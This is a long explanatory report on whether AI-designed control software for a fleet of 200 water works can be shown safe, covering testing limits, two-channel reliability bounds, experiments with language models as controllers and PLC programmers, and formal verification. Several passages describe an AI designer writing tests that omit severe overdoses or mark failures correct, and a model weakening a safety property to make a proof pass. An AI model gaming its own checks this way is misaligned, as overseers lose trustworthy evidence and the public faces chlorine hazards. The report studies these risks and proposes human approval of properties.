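Engineers could avoid some of this guesswork by testing. If a system fails on each demand with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3/p demands, so a tester who sees that many without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the true probability is below p. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with that confidence therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

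Such testing is feasible for some protection layers. A simulator that handles one demand a second would need a little over eight hours. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) think random testing can provide strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the tests occur with the same probabilities as the demands in real operation and the tester has a sound way of judging whether the system responded correctly.

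An AI designer can undermine both conditions if it also writes the tests. A model that treats top-of-range readings as a sign of a broken analyser may omit severe overdoses from all 30,000 tests, or mark a failure to respond to them as correct.

A much smaller test could show that the works designed entirely by AI is no worse than the original one. Both layers would have to fail together in less than 1 per cent of overdoses, and showing this takes about 300 representative overdoses without a joint failure. The better controller causes only two overdoses a year across all 200 works, so waiting for 300 would take 150 years. Engineers therefore have to simulate them, and to be representative the simulation has to include causes that nobody has thought of.

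Testing can't practically show that a system meets the strictest reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, the mean time between failures would be about ten billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

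Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to below 0.001 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. An AI that repairs bugs in seconds would barely shorten this, because almost all of the time is spent waiting for bugs to cause failures. Each repair also produces a new program, so the old program's failure-free record no longer applies.

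The paper allows an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from a million years to about 16 months. The paper warns that this is optimistic, because slow systems usually need more time per input and someone must check each answer. A shutdown system at a water works comes fairly close to the exception, since real demands on it are rare. The dosing controller falls outside it because it runs continuously and its past readings affect what it does next. To support a claim of 0.01 overdoses a year, the utility would need about 300 years of failure-free operation.

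Two hundred works running the same program would accumulate 300 years of operating experience in 18 months. This supports standardising on one controller when faults have local triggers, such as unusual river water, because each works operates under different conditions, but not when faults have a common trigger. Suppose all 200 works run for ten years without trouble. If failures are independent, these 2,000 years of experience support a yearly failure probability below about 0.15 per cent per works. If a flaw would make all the works fail in the same year, the ten years count as only ten trials. Such a flaw could have a yearly probability as high as 26 per cent and still have a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in that time.

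Testing is no better at establishing that two systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who therefore concluded that the versions fail independently would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

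Other specialists have reached similar conclusions about software. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that developers of software for the most critical roles usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. They later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours or cycles had prompted the 1993 paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

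Most of these limits apply equally to software that people write, but they still weaken the case for an AI designer because an engineering firm can cite decades of service from similar controllers. A utility that wants the AI's tenfold improvement has to take much of it on trust until its own operating record is long enough to confirm it.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that two systems fail independently. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, each able to shut down the reactor by itself. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it had to meet a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

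The complex system is channel A, and pA is the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning its design will never cause a critical failure however long it operates. The probability that B is not perfect is pB.

If A works on a given demand, the plant is safe. If B is perfect, the plant is safe whatever A does. The only dangerous combination is that A fails and B is imperfect. The two authors then assume the worst, that an imperfect B always fails when A fails. This gives

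P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB
= pA × pB

The last step works because any flaw in B is a permanent part of its design, so once pA is known, an engineer who learns that B is flawed can't better predict whether A will fail on a given demand. If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the probability that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is invalid for two fallible channels, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of demands are difficult, each channel independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on any other. Each channel then has a PFD of 0.001, and multiplying the two gives 1 in 1,000,000. But both channels fail on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of difficult demands, so the true figure is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If channel A fails, the demand must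 be a difficult one, so channel B's probability of failure rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

The bound holds only if "perfect" means that channel B has no critical failures in the real plant. A valid proof that B meets its specification is not enough, because the specification can be wrong. For example, a shutdown device could provably meet a specification under which it ignores readings at the top of the range, and it would still be imperfect. The channels must also share almost no machinery. The basic calculation leaves out hardware failures, which engineers can add separately.

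In practice nobody knows pA and pB, and beliefs about them are rarely independent. If A fails in testing because its developers misread a requirement, an assessor should worry that B's developers misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that some common fault makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

This calculation has the same form as the one for the water works, where the common term was 0.02. The authors suggest a C of 0.00001 for a well-designed system, and with the values above the total is then about 0.00002. If C is 0.02, improving the channels cannot bring the total below 0.02.

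When an AI designs the system, the dispute is therefore mostly about C. An assessor might accept 0.00001 if a model designed the complex channel and engineers derived the simple one separately from the plant's safety requirements. It would be hard to find evidence for the same figure if one model had interpreted the requirements for both channels. Keeping the model out of channel B takes little effort, because people can easily design a device that stops a pump when chlorine exceeds a fixed limit.

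The other difficult quantity is pB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for thoroughly analysed software, but admit that "we really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice". They suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs that a given development process could produce, with pB as the share of those programs that are flawed. Nobody pays 300 human teams to write the same shutdown device, but engineers could have an AI generate many versions, put them all through the same tests and proofs, and have experts examine the survivors for dangerous faults. Finding none in 300 survivors would support a pB below 1 per cent. But the experts could count only the faults they recognise, so they would miss any that came from a false assumption in the AI's programs that they also held.

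Later work relaxes the need for exact values. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) develops the two-channel analysis further, and Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule from this line of work as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that pA is below 0.0001, and 90 per cent confident that pB is below 0.0001, can be 85 per cent confident that the system's PFD is below one in 100 million. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a channel that is "quasi-perfect", or nearly perfect. For a fleet, the 15 per cent doubt matters more than the claim of one in 100 million. If all 200 works run the same two channels, the doubt applies to all of them at once, and building more works does not average it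 out.

A second channel also adds a danger, because either channel can act when nothing is wrong. A needless shutdown at a reactor is safe but costly, while one at a water works may leave a hospital without water. Littlewood and Rushby treat these false shutdowns separately and point out that they don't become less frequent when real emergencies are rare, because the device can misfire at any time. If the simple devices at all 200 works contain the same calendar error, they could cut off the whole country's water on a day when every dosing controller is working properly.

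## Experiments with models as controllers and as authors of controllers

The calculations so far used invented figures for how often an AI-designed controller fails. Researchers have measured some failure rates, both for models that act as controllers and for models that write controllers, using tabletop rigs, simulated machines and programming exercises. None of the experiments below involved a real water works, power grid or other infrastructure.

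### Models that run the plant

In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to control a miniature greenhouse, an acrylic box about half a metre wide that contains a live plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. At each step, the model receives a prompt with the target, current and outside temperatures. It outputs a heater setting between 0 and 1, an on or off setting for the fan, and a short reason.

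The simplest version had only this prompt. Others could search a database of earlier runs, or test settings on a predictive model of the greenhouse before choosing one. All of them followed the target temperature, but these additions did not reliably make them more accurate. The version with the database and one of those with a predictive model had the smallest errors, and a prompt-only version came close. The researchers could also change the controller's priorities by rewording the prompt. When they asked for less use of the fan, every version used it less, though some then cooled too slowly when the target fell. The paper does not show whether GPT-4o beats a conventional controller. The group leaves that comparison to a companion paper, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025).

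In one published failure, the greenhouse was at 28.4°C and the target was 31°C. The model had been prompted to consult an earlier experiment, but the query that should have fetched the temperatures never ran. The model still set the heater to 0.75, turned on the fan and cited "historical data" as its reason. The air outside was at 22.6°C, so the fan worked against the heater. The researchers suggest that the controller should act only if the query has returned at least one row of data.

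Another example, which the paper presents as a success, also contains a mistake. The target was 30°C, and the predictor forecast 30.1°C with the heater at full power and 28.9°C at a setting of 0.8. The published summary of the run wrongly lists 0.8 as the setting that came closest to the target. The model chose 0.8, and its stated reason was that full power might overshoot. Rasheed and colleagues argue that written reasons make this kind of control easier to audit, but that is true only if the auditor checks the reasons against the numbers.

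In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) compared models with a PID controller, the standard industrial type. A PID controller has the two feedback terms of the dosing controller and a third that responds to how fast the error is changing. The task was to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. One model agent proposed power settings. Other agents checked whether the settings would bring the temperature closer to the target and stay within the power limits, and sent back any that failed for revision.

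The abstract describes the models' performance as similar to PID control. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for the PID controller. In a simulation of the heaters, GPT-3.5's error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the PID controller's 0.21. The newer GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5, with an error of 0.82 degrees, and small models that ran on a local computer were off by about two degrees.

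The simulation also did not show the effect of delay, because the researchers paused the plant while the model worked. On the physical heaters, the model took an average of 34 seconds, and up to 73, to make a decision. The heaters kept running on the previous command in the meantime, so the temperatures no longer matched the ones the model had started from. This led to more revisions and longer delays. A half-minute delay would do little harm in the slow dosing loop, but a power grid's protection has to trip a breaker within a fraction of a second.

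The models also got the physics wrong. Vyas and Mercangöz compared a model's temperature forecast with the solution of the heater's equation. Between the third and the thirtieth second, the temperature should have risen by about half a degree, but the model forecast a rise of 3.7 degrees. Some answers left out heat losses or calculated the whole period in one large step, when the equation needs many small ones. In another case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. A few lines of tested code would get the arithmetic right every time, which is a reason to have a model write code for the calculation rather than perform it.

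The same researchers also tested planning with finite-state machines, which map a plant's operating modes and the permitted moves between them, for example from "pump stopped" to "pump starting". They generated random machines with 4 to 25 modes and asked models for a path from a faulty mode to normal operation. (The abstract mentions 180 machines, but the results cover 200, with 20 at each of ten sizes.) GPT-4o gave a valid path on its first attempt in 93 per cent of cases. A checker reported any forbidden move, and within five retries GPT-4o found a valid path every time. A small LLaMA model managed 61 per cent overall and 30 per cent on the largest machines. On retries, models often returned a path that the new prompt had ruled out.

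GPT-4o's perfect score depended on a checker programmed with every permitted move. Vyas and Mercangöz want models to help with rare faults that operators have never seen, but the full set of permitted moves may not be known for those faults.

In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), Du and Chan recommend that a language model supervise a fast conventional controller rather than control equipment directly. At the water works, the model might send a new chlorine target every few minutes, and the PLC would keep the last target whenever the model failed to respond. Engineers can analyse slow or failed model calls with the methods they already use for controllers that receive late, missing or rounded signals.

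False answers are harder to handle. Du and Chan treat them as disturbances of limited size. If the fast controller can absorb such disturbances, the plant should stay near its target, and how near depends on the size of the model's errors and the time between its answers. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of stability proofs the field's central open problem. The greenhouse failure shows why it is difficult to assume that errors are limited in size. Once the model had no data, only the heater's maximum power limited how wrong its setting could be.

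### Models that write the controller

The experiment closest to a water works gave models only a small part of the design. In a plant with several linked tanks, a designer has to decide which pump or valve should respond to which level sensor, and in what order to tune the resulting loops. *Automating Control System Design* (Ares-Milian, Provan and Quinones-Grueiro, 2025) found that language models could make these decisions with over 97 per cent accuracy for a family of such plants. A conventional optimiser chose the controllers' constants. Tuning the loops in the correct order improved the finished controllers' performance by up to 52 per cent. An engineer can check a short list of sensors and pumps in minutes, so the models' remaining errors are not very worrying.

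A whole PLC program is harder to write and to check. Reported success rates also depend on whether success means that the program compiles, that it behaves correctly in tests, or that it also follows safety rules while doing so. Compiling only means that software can translate the program into something a computer can run.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, measured how often control programs written by AI models compile and how often they behave correctly. They collected 301 small control programs, prepared a description of each, and asked eight models to write a program from the description. They ran the model's program and the original on the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan (one pass through the PLC's cycle). On a single attempt, 85 per cent of the models' programs compiled and 75 per cent matched the original after every scan. GPT-5.5,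 a 2026 model from OpenAI, did best, with 97 per cent compiling and 84 per cent matching. Success fell with length, from 87 per cent for originals of at most 20 lines to 49 per cent for those of more than 80.

Testing a control program's safety requires a plant that responds to it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (*PLCWorld*, 2026) therefore connected AI-written programs to simulated factory machines in 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or handing over a workpiece. They ran each program under several conditions, such as slower or faster devices, for a total of 473 test cases. They recorded separately whether the machines completed the task and whether they broke a safety rule, such as a ban on moving without an interlock. Across three rounds, GPT-5.5's programs passed an initial check of format and signals in 98 per cent of cases but completed the task in only 63 per cent.

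| Tasks for GPT-5.5's programs | Task completed (%) | Safety rule broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control, easy | 73 | 2 |
| Motion control, medium | 76 | 7 |
| Motion control, hard | 16 | 65 |
| Material handling, easy | 98 | 0 |
| Material handling, medium | 93 | 2 |
| Material handling, hard | 28 | 32 |

A program can break a safety rule while completing its task, or stop halfway without causing harm. On the hard material-handling tasks, where independent jobs share equipment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 22 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 completed 4 per cent, yet both broke a safety rule in a little over half of the cases that ran. A utility that chose a model by task completion alone would therefore learn little about its safety.

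Neither benchmark shows how well engineers would do. Chen and colleagues treat the original program as correct by definition, and Kim and colleagues' reference programs completed every task because the researchers had used them to validate the benchmark. An engineer's first draft might also fail, so the results don't show that AI writes worse controllers than people do. They do show that nobody should install a model's first attempt without review, but Rivelli does not propose doing so.

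The results also depend heavily on the model and the test. GPT-4o completed 2 per cent of Kim and colleagues' cases, while GPT-5.5 completed 63 per cent. Part of the difference comes from format, since only 15 per cent of GPT-4o's cases passed the initial check. In Chen and colleagues' simpler exercises, the two models were much closer, at 73 and 84 per cent.

Several systems try to improve on a single attempt by giving the model feedback from compilers, tests or proof tools. LLM4PLC did this in 2024, and Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and *SemaPLC* (2026) followed. Kim and colleagues adapted all four to run on GPT-5.5. The adapted systems completed 53 to 63 per cent of cases, while GPT-5.5 alone completed 61 per cent in a matching run. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. The original systems might do better, because the adaptations had limits on time and computing.

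Passing a system's own checks was a poor guide to safety. In the LLM4PLC version, 99 of the 100 final programs compiled, yet 44 per cent of the cases that reached the simulation ended in failure, a broken safety rule or both. Programs that passed the checks in the *SemaPLC* version still broke a safety rule in 20 per cent of cases. Formal proof looked like a better guide when it succeeded. In the Agents4PLC version, the 11 programs that passed a proof of their required properties completed 37 of 40 cases without breaking a safety rule. But these programs may have had the easiest tasks, and the proof tool ran out of time on 69 others.

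Chen and colleagues gained more by having a model write five programs, repair those that did not compile, and choose one by running tests it had written itself. This raised the share of correct programs from 75 to 83 per cent. But the tests were unreliable. In a smaller trial, almost half of the usable test suites rejected a correct program.

Chen and colleagues also examined 157 programs that ran but behaved wrongly. The main error was in how the program updated its outputs in 27 per cent of them, in arithmetic or limits in 22 per cent, and in the timing or order of actions in 16 per cent. Many errors lasted only a few scans. One program had to store four bits in a row and shift each along one place when a new bit arrived. GPT-4o's version copied the new bit into the first place, then the first place into the second, and so on, so the new bit filled all four. The output was wrong for two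 scans, until a reset cleared everything.

Testing only the final output misses this error, and would have missed 98 across the 157 programs. Two wrong scans would make little difference to a chlorine dose, because the water mixes in the tank, but they could open a circuit breaker.

### How a misread signal becomes a permanent fault

Kim and colleagues traced one error from the task description to the machine. A gripper has to release a workpiece onto a receiver. According to the description, input X22 turns on once the receiver has the workpiece. The Agents4PLC version treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, and wrote a program that opens the gripper only when X22 is on. But X22 cannot turn on until the gripper opens, so in all three test conditions the gripper stayed shut and the task never finished.

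The program had passed its formal check. The properties in that check came from the same misreading, and one of them required X22 to be on whenever the program opened the gripper. The proof tool also had no model of the machines, so it allowed X22 to turn on at any time, including before the gripper opened. In those cases, the program satisfied the properties. The deadlock appeared only when the simulated machines had to produce the X22 signal.

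The contact-time error in the dosing controller is of the same kind. The model misread one sentence, and the program repeats the resulting error every time it runs.

The error was harmless in the simulation because the gripper held on, but it could be dangerous in a backup system. Suppose a model made the same mistake about a standby pump at a water works, and wrote a program that starts the pump only when a sensor shows water flowing through it. Nobody would notice while the main pump was running. A technician who tested the logic by switching on the flow signal by hand would see the standby pump start and approve the program. If all 200 works had this program, each would have a standby pump that never starts.

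Fixed code does have an advantage here, because correcting one line would remove the fault for good. Correcting a live model through its prompt is less certain, as the repeated paths in Vyas and Mercangöz's planning test show. Main pumps usually fail at different times, so the first works to lose its pump would probably warn the other 199. But they would get no warning if one event, such as a regional power dip, stopped all the main pumps at once.

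### The two placements on the same task

In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o both solve control problems directly and write code for software that solves them. In each problem, a simulated vehicle has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The researchers described each of 20 layouts in three wordings, which gave 60 descriptions.

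GPT-4o succeeded in 7 of the 60 cases when it solved the problem itself. When it instead translated the description into code for a control-design program called Dionysos, 34 were correct. The researchers added a second GPT-4o agent that compared the code with the description and reported any errors it found. This raised the number to 39 and stopped most of the incorrect code from running.

Dionysos divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell and each command, it works out every cell the vehicle might reach next. It then looks for commands that lead to the target and can never lead into an obstacle. As long as these calculations cover everything the vehicle can do, the finished controller provably avoids the obstacles as the code describes them. If GPT-4o gets the corner of a building wrong in that code, the controller avoids the wrong shape and could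 hit the real building.

The wording of the description also mattered. The code-writing agent alone produced correct code for 14 of the 20 layouts in at least one of the three wordings, but for only 9 in all three. Two engineers who describe the same plant differently could therefore get one correct controller and one faulty one. The researchers limited the writer and checker to two rounds of correction because, in longer exchanges, the writer sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid and the checker accepted it.

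These results are good evidence that a model does better when it leaves the control problem to exact software, but they are weaker evidence about mediated control. The direct version seems to have planned a whole route at once, whereas a model in the loop could watch the vehicle and correct its course. In the code-writing version, GPT-4o also had the easier job of filling in boundaries and coordinates, while software written by people designed the controller. Rivelli wants the AI to devise the control algorithm itself.

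In the planning test with finite-state machines, Vyas and Mercangöz called GPT-4o again for every path. It took about three or four seconds and sometimes chose a longer route than necessary. A textbook search routine always finds a shortest path through a machine with 25 modes, in a tiny fraction of a second. A model would have to write that routine only once, and engineers could test it on thousands of random machines before relying on it. The researchers did not test this approach. A live model might still be useful for faults missing from the state machine, which the search routine could not plan for, but the test did not cover such faults either.

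Comparing the placements across experiments would be misleading because the experiments with a model in the loop used models released in 2024 or earlier, while the best PLC programs came from 2026 models. GPT-5.5 far outperformed GPT-4o as a programmer, so it might also be a much better live controller than the published figures for older models suggest.

### Rare errors and shared errors

Most of these failure rates are for output that no engineer has reviewed, and they are far higher than any plant would accept. Catastrophic risk depends on the errors that remain after review and testing, and these experiments are too small to measure how often those occur. Vyas and Mercangöz timed 53 decisions on the physical heater rig. Even 53 perfect decisions would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the model fails less than about 6 per cent of the time.

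A perfect score on Kim and colleagues' 473 cases would lower that figure to about 0.6 per cent if the cases were independent. But each program is tested on several cases, so a cautious tester would count only the 100 programs and could claim a failure rate below 3 per cent. The cases also stay within the operating conditions that the task descriptions allow, so they would not include a sensor fault that nobody thought to describe. The researchers have not compared the simulated machines with real ones.

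Chen and colleagues' data contain some evidence about shared errors, although the researchers did not analyse the data for that purpose. Eight models each wrote five programs for each of the 301 tasks, making 2,408 sets of five. If attempts had failed independently at each model's first-attempt failure rate, only about six sets would have contained no correct program. The actual number was 327, even after the models had repaired programs that did not compile. A model that gets a task wrong once therefore tends to get it wrong again.

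Changing the model helps less than it would if models failed independently. The 157 wrong programs in the detailed analysis came from single attempts by five models from three developers. Independent failures would have been spread over about 127 tasks, but these fell on only 69. Models that fail at the same task may make different mistakes, and a difficult task or an unclear description can mislead engineers too. Still, a utility that asked for a separate program for each of its 200 works, even from several suppliers, could not assume that correct programs at some works would make up for faults at others. If the description misled the models, many of the 200 programs could be wrong at the same time.

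## Experiments on finding design errors by test, proof and second model

The number of a model's mistakes that reach a plant depends on how engineers check the program before it runs there. They can test it on examples, prove something about it, or have a second model look for errors. Tests are easy to run, but no practical number of them covers every combination of sensor readings. A proof can cover them all, sometimes in a fraction of a second, but only for the property that somebody specified.

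### Proving that the pump stops

Suppose the property is "the pump is off whenever the flow is zero". It matters because chlorine pumped into standing water builds up and then moves towards customers when the flow returns. On its own, the dosing equation guarantees this property, because it multiplies everything else by the flow. But suppose the pump runs unevenly at very low speeds, so the AI designer has added a line that raises any command below 0.05 kilograms an hour, including zero, to 0.05.

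Engineers can check the property with a model checker. It turns the control program into equations that link the values at the end of a scan to the values at the start, and it lets the sensor readings take any value. An engineer states the property as the condition that if flow = 0, then command = 0. A solver then searches for a counterexample, which is a set of values that satisfies the equations but violates the condition. Here it finds one at once, and an engineer can follow it by hand. With no flow, the dosing equation gives zero, the added line raises this to 0.05, and the pump starts.

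If the designer adds a last line that sets the command to zero whenever the flow is zero, no such values exist, and the solver can establish that without trying every value. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) explains that the solver can reason about all 65,536 values of a 16-bit number in a single query.

Checking one scan is not always enough, because controllers store values from one scan to the next. Suppose an idle pump tends to seize, so the program ends with a line that runs it briefly once every 10,000 scans, whatever the flow. Bounded checking, which searches for a violation within a fixed number of consecutive scans, say 20, would find none. At ten scans a second, the pump would start in standing water about 17 minutes after the controller started.

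An unbounded proof has to cover every future scan. One method, k-induction, starts with a base case that checks the first k scans. The inductive step then takes any k consecutive scans in which the property holds and checks whether the next scan can violate it. If both checks succeed, the property holds on every scan. The inductive step fails for the program with the line that exercises the pump, because the solver can start from a state in which the counter has almost reached 10,000. The tool then reports "unknown". It may report the same for a safe program, because the solver can also start from states that never occur in practice.

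The physics laboratory CERN has used such a tool, its own PLCverif, on real equipment since 2019. According to Dantas and colleagues, it found safety violations in a particle-beam interlock system that had passed manual review. Its default engine does only bounded checking, but PLCverif can also use other engines that produce unbounded proofs.

### What the 2026 tools could prove

Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior's *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) describes a later version of their tool, which checks ladder diagrams, a PLC language drawn like an electrical relay circuit. They ran it on 241 versions of small control programs with known answers. It proved 127 safe and found violations in 90. It rejected 17 because they used features it does not support. In the remaining seven, the tool's "safe" verdict depended on a number overflowing, so the researchers did not count it as correct. No verdict contradicted the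 known answers, one of which the researchers had corrected after an earlier run. A typical check took about 0.03 seconds.

The researchers wrote most of the programs themselves, which weakens the result. But PLCverif, which uses a different translation and a different prover, agreed with their tool on all 207 programs that they could run through both. The researchers also collected 413 ladder programs by other people from the code-sharing site GitHub, mostly teaching and hobby projects, but their tool accepted only 115. For 104 of these, they could compare the tool's translation with that of an established compiler, and the two always matched. Half of the 104 had six elements or fewer, so the matches are little evidence of how the tool would handle a full program for a water works.

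The tool has a more basic limit when safety depends on a program's history. Every safety proof in the main test was for a property that a single scan preserves, like the zero-flow rule with its last line. The researchers then generated programs with history-dependent safety, such as two counters that count the same pulses and must always agree. The tool found every planted bug but could not prove any of the safe versions. PLCverif proved them all, using an engine that computes every state the program can reach. An "unknown" verdict may therefore reflect the tool's limits more than a fault in the program, and a utility should probably own more than one tool.

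Proofs about timing also depend on how long the controller takes to complete each scan. Dantas and colleagues proved a limit of 50 milliseconds for a program that runs every 10 milliseconds. When they let a single scan take 40 milliseconds, the limit rose to 80. The original proof was valid, but its assumption about scan time no longer held. The extra 30 milliseconds would not matter for a dosing pump but might for a grid's protection system.

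Verification tools can model timers differently. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior's *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) presents an earlier collection of 50 programs in 83 versions. Their tool could read 45 of these, and the other 38 were in formats it did not accept. It gave the expected verdict on 43 and "unknown" on two, which an unrelated checker, nuXmv, proved safe. When the researchers converted the programs with timers and counters to a format the tool accepted, the expected verdicts no longer applied, because the tool's timers behaved differently from those in the model behind the verdicts. An engineer who proves a program safe with one tool's timer therefore needs to confirm that the PLC's timer works the same way.

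### Where verified software still fails

The control programs in these tests are small, but other researchers have looked for bugs in much larger verified software. Compilers are important because the processor runs the compiler's translation of a program, and a compiler bug can make that translation behave differently from the program that was proved correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had at some point produced wrong code without a warning.

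One of these was CompCert, whose developers had proved that much of it translates programs correctly. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in a part at the front that the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete formal description of the processor, though a later tool rejected the faulty instructions. In the middle part, where the other compilers had most of their bugs, they found none in CompCert after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that proof removes errors that ordinary testing misses. The proof still depends on its definitions, however, and Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later pointed out on his blog that confidence in CompCert requires checking that its formal versions of the C language and the processor are right.

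Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
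| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors, particularly in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to write, but found none there. The errors they found elsewhere were often mundane. One server assumed that a single read from the network would deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Two of the bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The three systems were research prototypes and are a small sample, but the pattern resembles CompCert's.

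The equivalent place in the dosing controller is the code that turns the flow meter's signal into a number. Suppose this code keeps reporting the last good reading when the signal wire breaks, and somebody then shuts the inlet valve. The program still receives a reading of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so it keeps the pump running in standing water. The proof is still correct because it covered only the reading, not the actual flow. Fonseca and colleagues found that a few hundred lines of connecting code accounted for most of the problems, and they built a set of tests for such code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A water works could run an inexpensive test of this kind by breaking each sensor signal in turn.

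A proof about the program applies to every one of the utility's 200 works that runs it, but a mistake in the specification or the connecting code also affects all of those works. Such mistakes make up a larger share of the errors that remain after proof.

### Who writes the specification

People write wrong specifications too. Dantas and colleagues give the example of a controller for a stairwell light that stays on for 20 seconds after someone walks past. An engineer might first write the property that the light is on only if the sensor detects motion or someone has switched the light on by hand. The tool produced a counterexample in which the light is still on just after the motion stops. The program was working as intended, so the property was wrong.

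In the same program, the tool also warned that two instructions could change the manual switch setting in one scan. When someone pressed the button, the first instruction turned the setting on and the second immediately turned it off, so the button could never turn on the light, and nothing in the drawing showed this.

The stairwell property was too strict, which is a safer mistake than making it too weak. When a correct program violates an overly strict property, the counterexample prompts someone to check the property. If a property is too weak, no counterexample prompts that check. The requirement for a steady chlorine residual is too weak because it leaves out contact time.

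Dantas and colleagues nearly made this mistake while preparing their benchmark. They were using two public collections of control programs, mostly for water treatment, in which each clean program is paired with a malicious version. The obvious safety property was that certain valves must not open in certain conditions. With that property, a prover would have verified every malicious program as safe, because the malicious code left the valves alone and instead stopped the controller from completing its scan. The researchers found this only by reading the code, and then chose a different property, that every scan must finish.

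A property can also be true because its condition never occurs. Suppose the flow meter has a slight offset and reads 0.3 cubic metres an hour when the pipe is shut. The property "the pump is off whenever the flow reading is zero" would then hold even if nothing in the program ever stopped the pump, because the reading is never zero. Tools can catch some of these cases by checking whether the condition can occur. Dantas and colleagues ran this check on 207 properties and found two whose conditions could not, one of them about a second pump that the program never starts. The check would miss the flow meter's offset, though, because a model checker lets the reading take any value, including zero.

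Kim and colleagues' factory simulations offer a little evidence on what happens when an AI writes both a program and the properties it is checked against. In their test of the Agents4PLC system, 11 programs passed a proof, including the gripper program that could never open its gripper. That program's three failed runs appear to account for all the failures among the 11, so one proved program in 11 was wrong, because the program and its properties contained the same misreading. With so few programs, the true share of wrong ones could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. Even the lower end, though tolerable for a first draft, is far too high for a shutdown system.

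The way such systems work could raise that share. When a proof fails, a model can repair the program or change the property. Weakening the property is often easier, and either change completes the task of producing a proved program. A model that misinterprets how the plant works may treat a counterexample that reveals a real hazard as an error in the property, and weaken the property to remove it. This can happen without bad intent. An engineer with a deadline may also be tempted to weaken a property, but usually has to explain the change to a colleague.

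A utility can remove the temptation by having people approve the properties before the model writes any code, and by treating any later change to a property as a change to the safety case. This is practical because properties are short. "The pump is off whenever the flow is zero" takes a few seconds to read, and someone who has never programmed a PLC can judge whether it is right. Judging whether the list is complete is much harder, because the person has to think of the hazard first, and a list of 50 sensible properties can make a missing one harder to notice.

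AI models may be useful for proposing extra properties to check. A model can easily suggest 30, and a person can discard the bad ones. Adding a property to the approved list cannot weaken the specification, as long as nobody removes another to make room for it. The danger comes from letting the model decide which properties are enough.

### Proof as a search for sabotage

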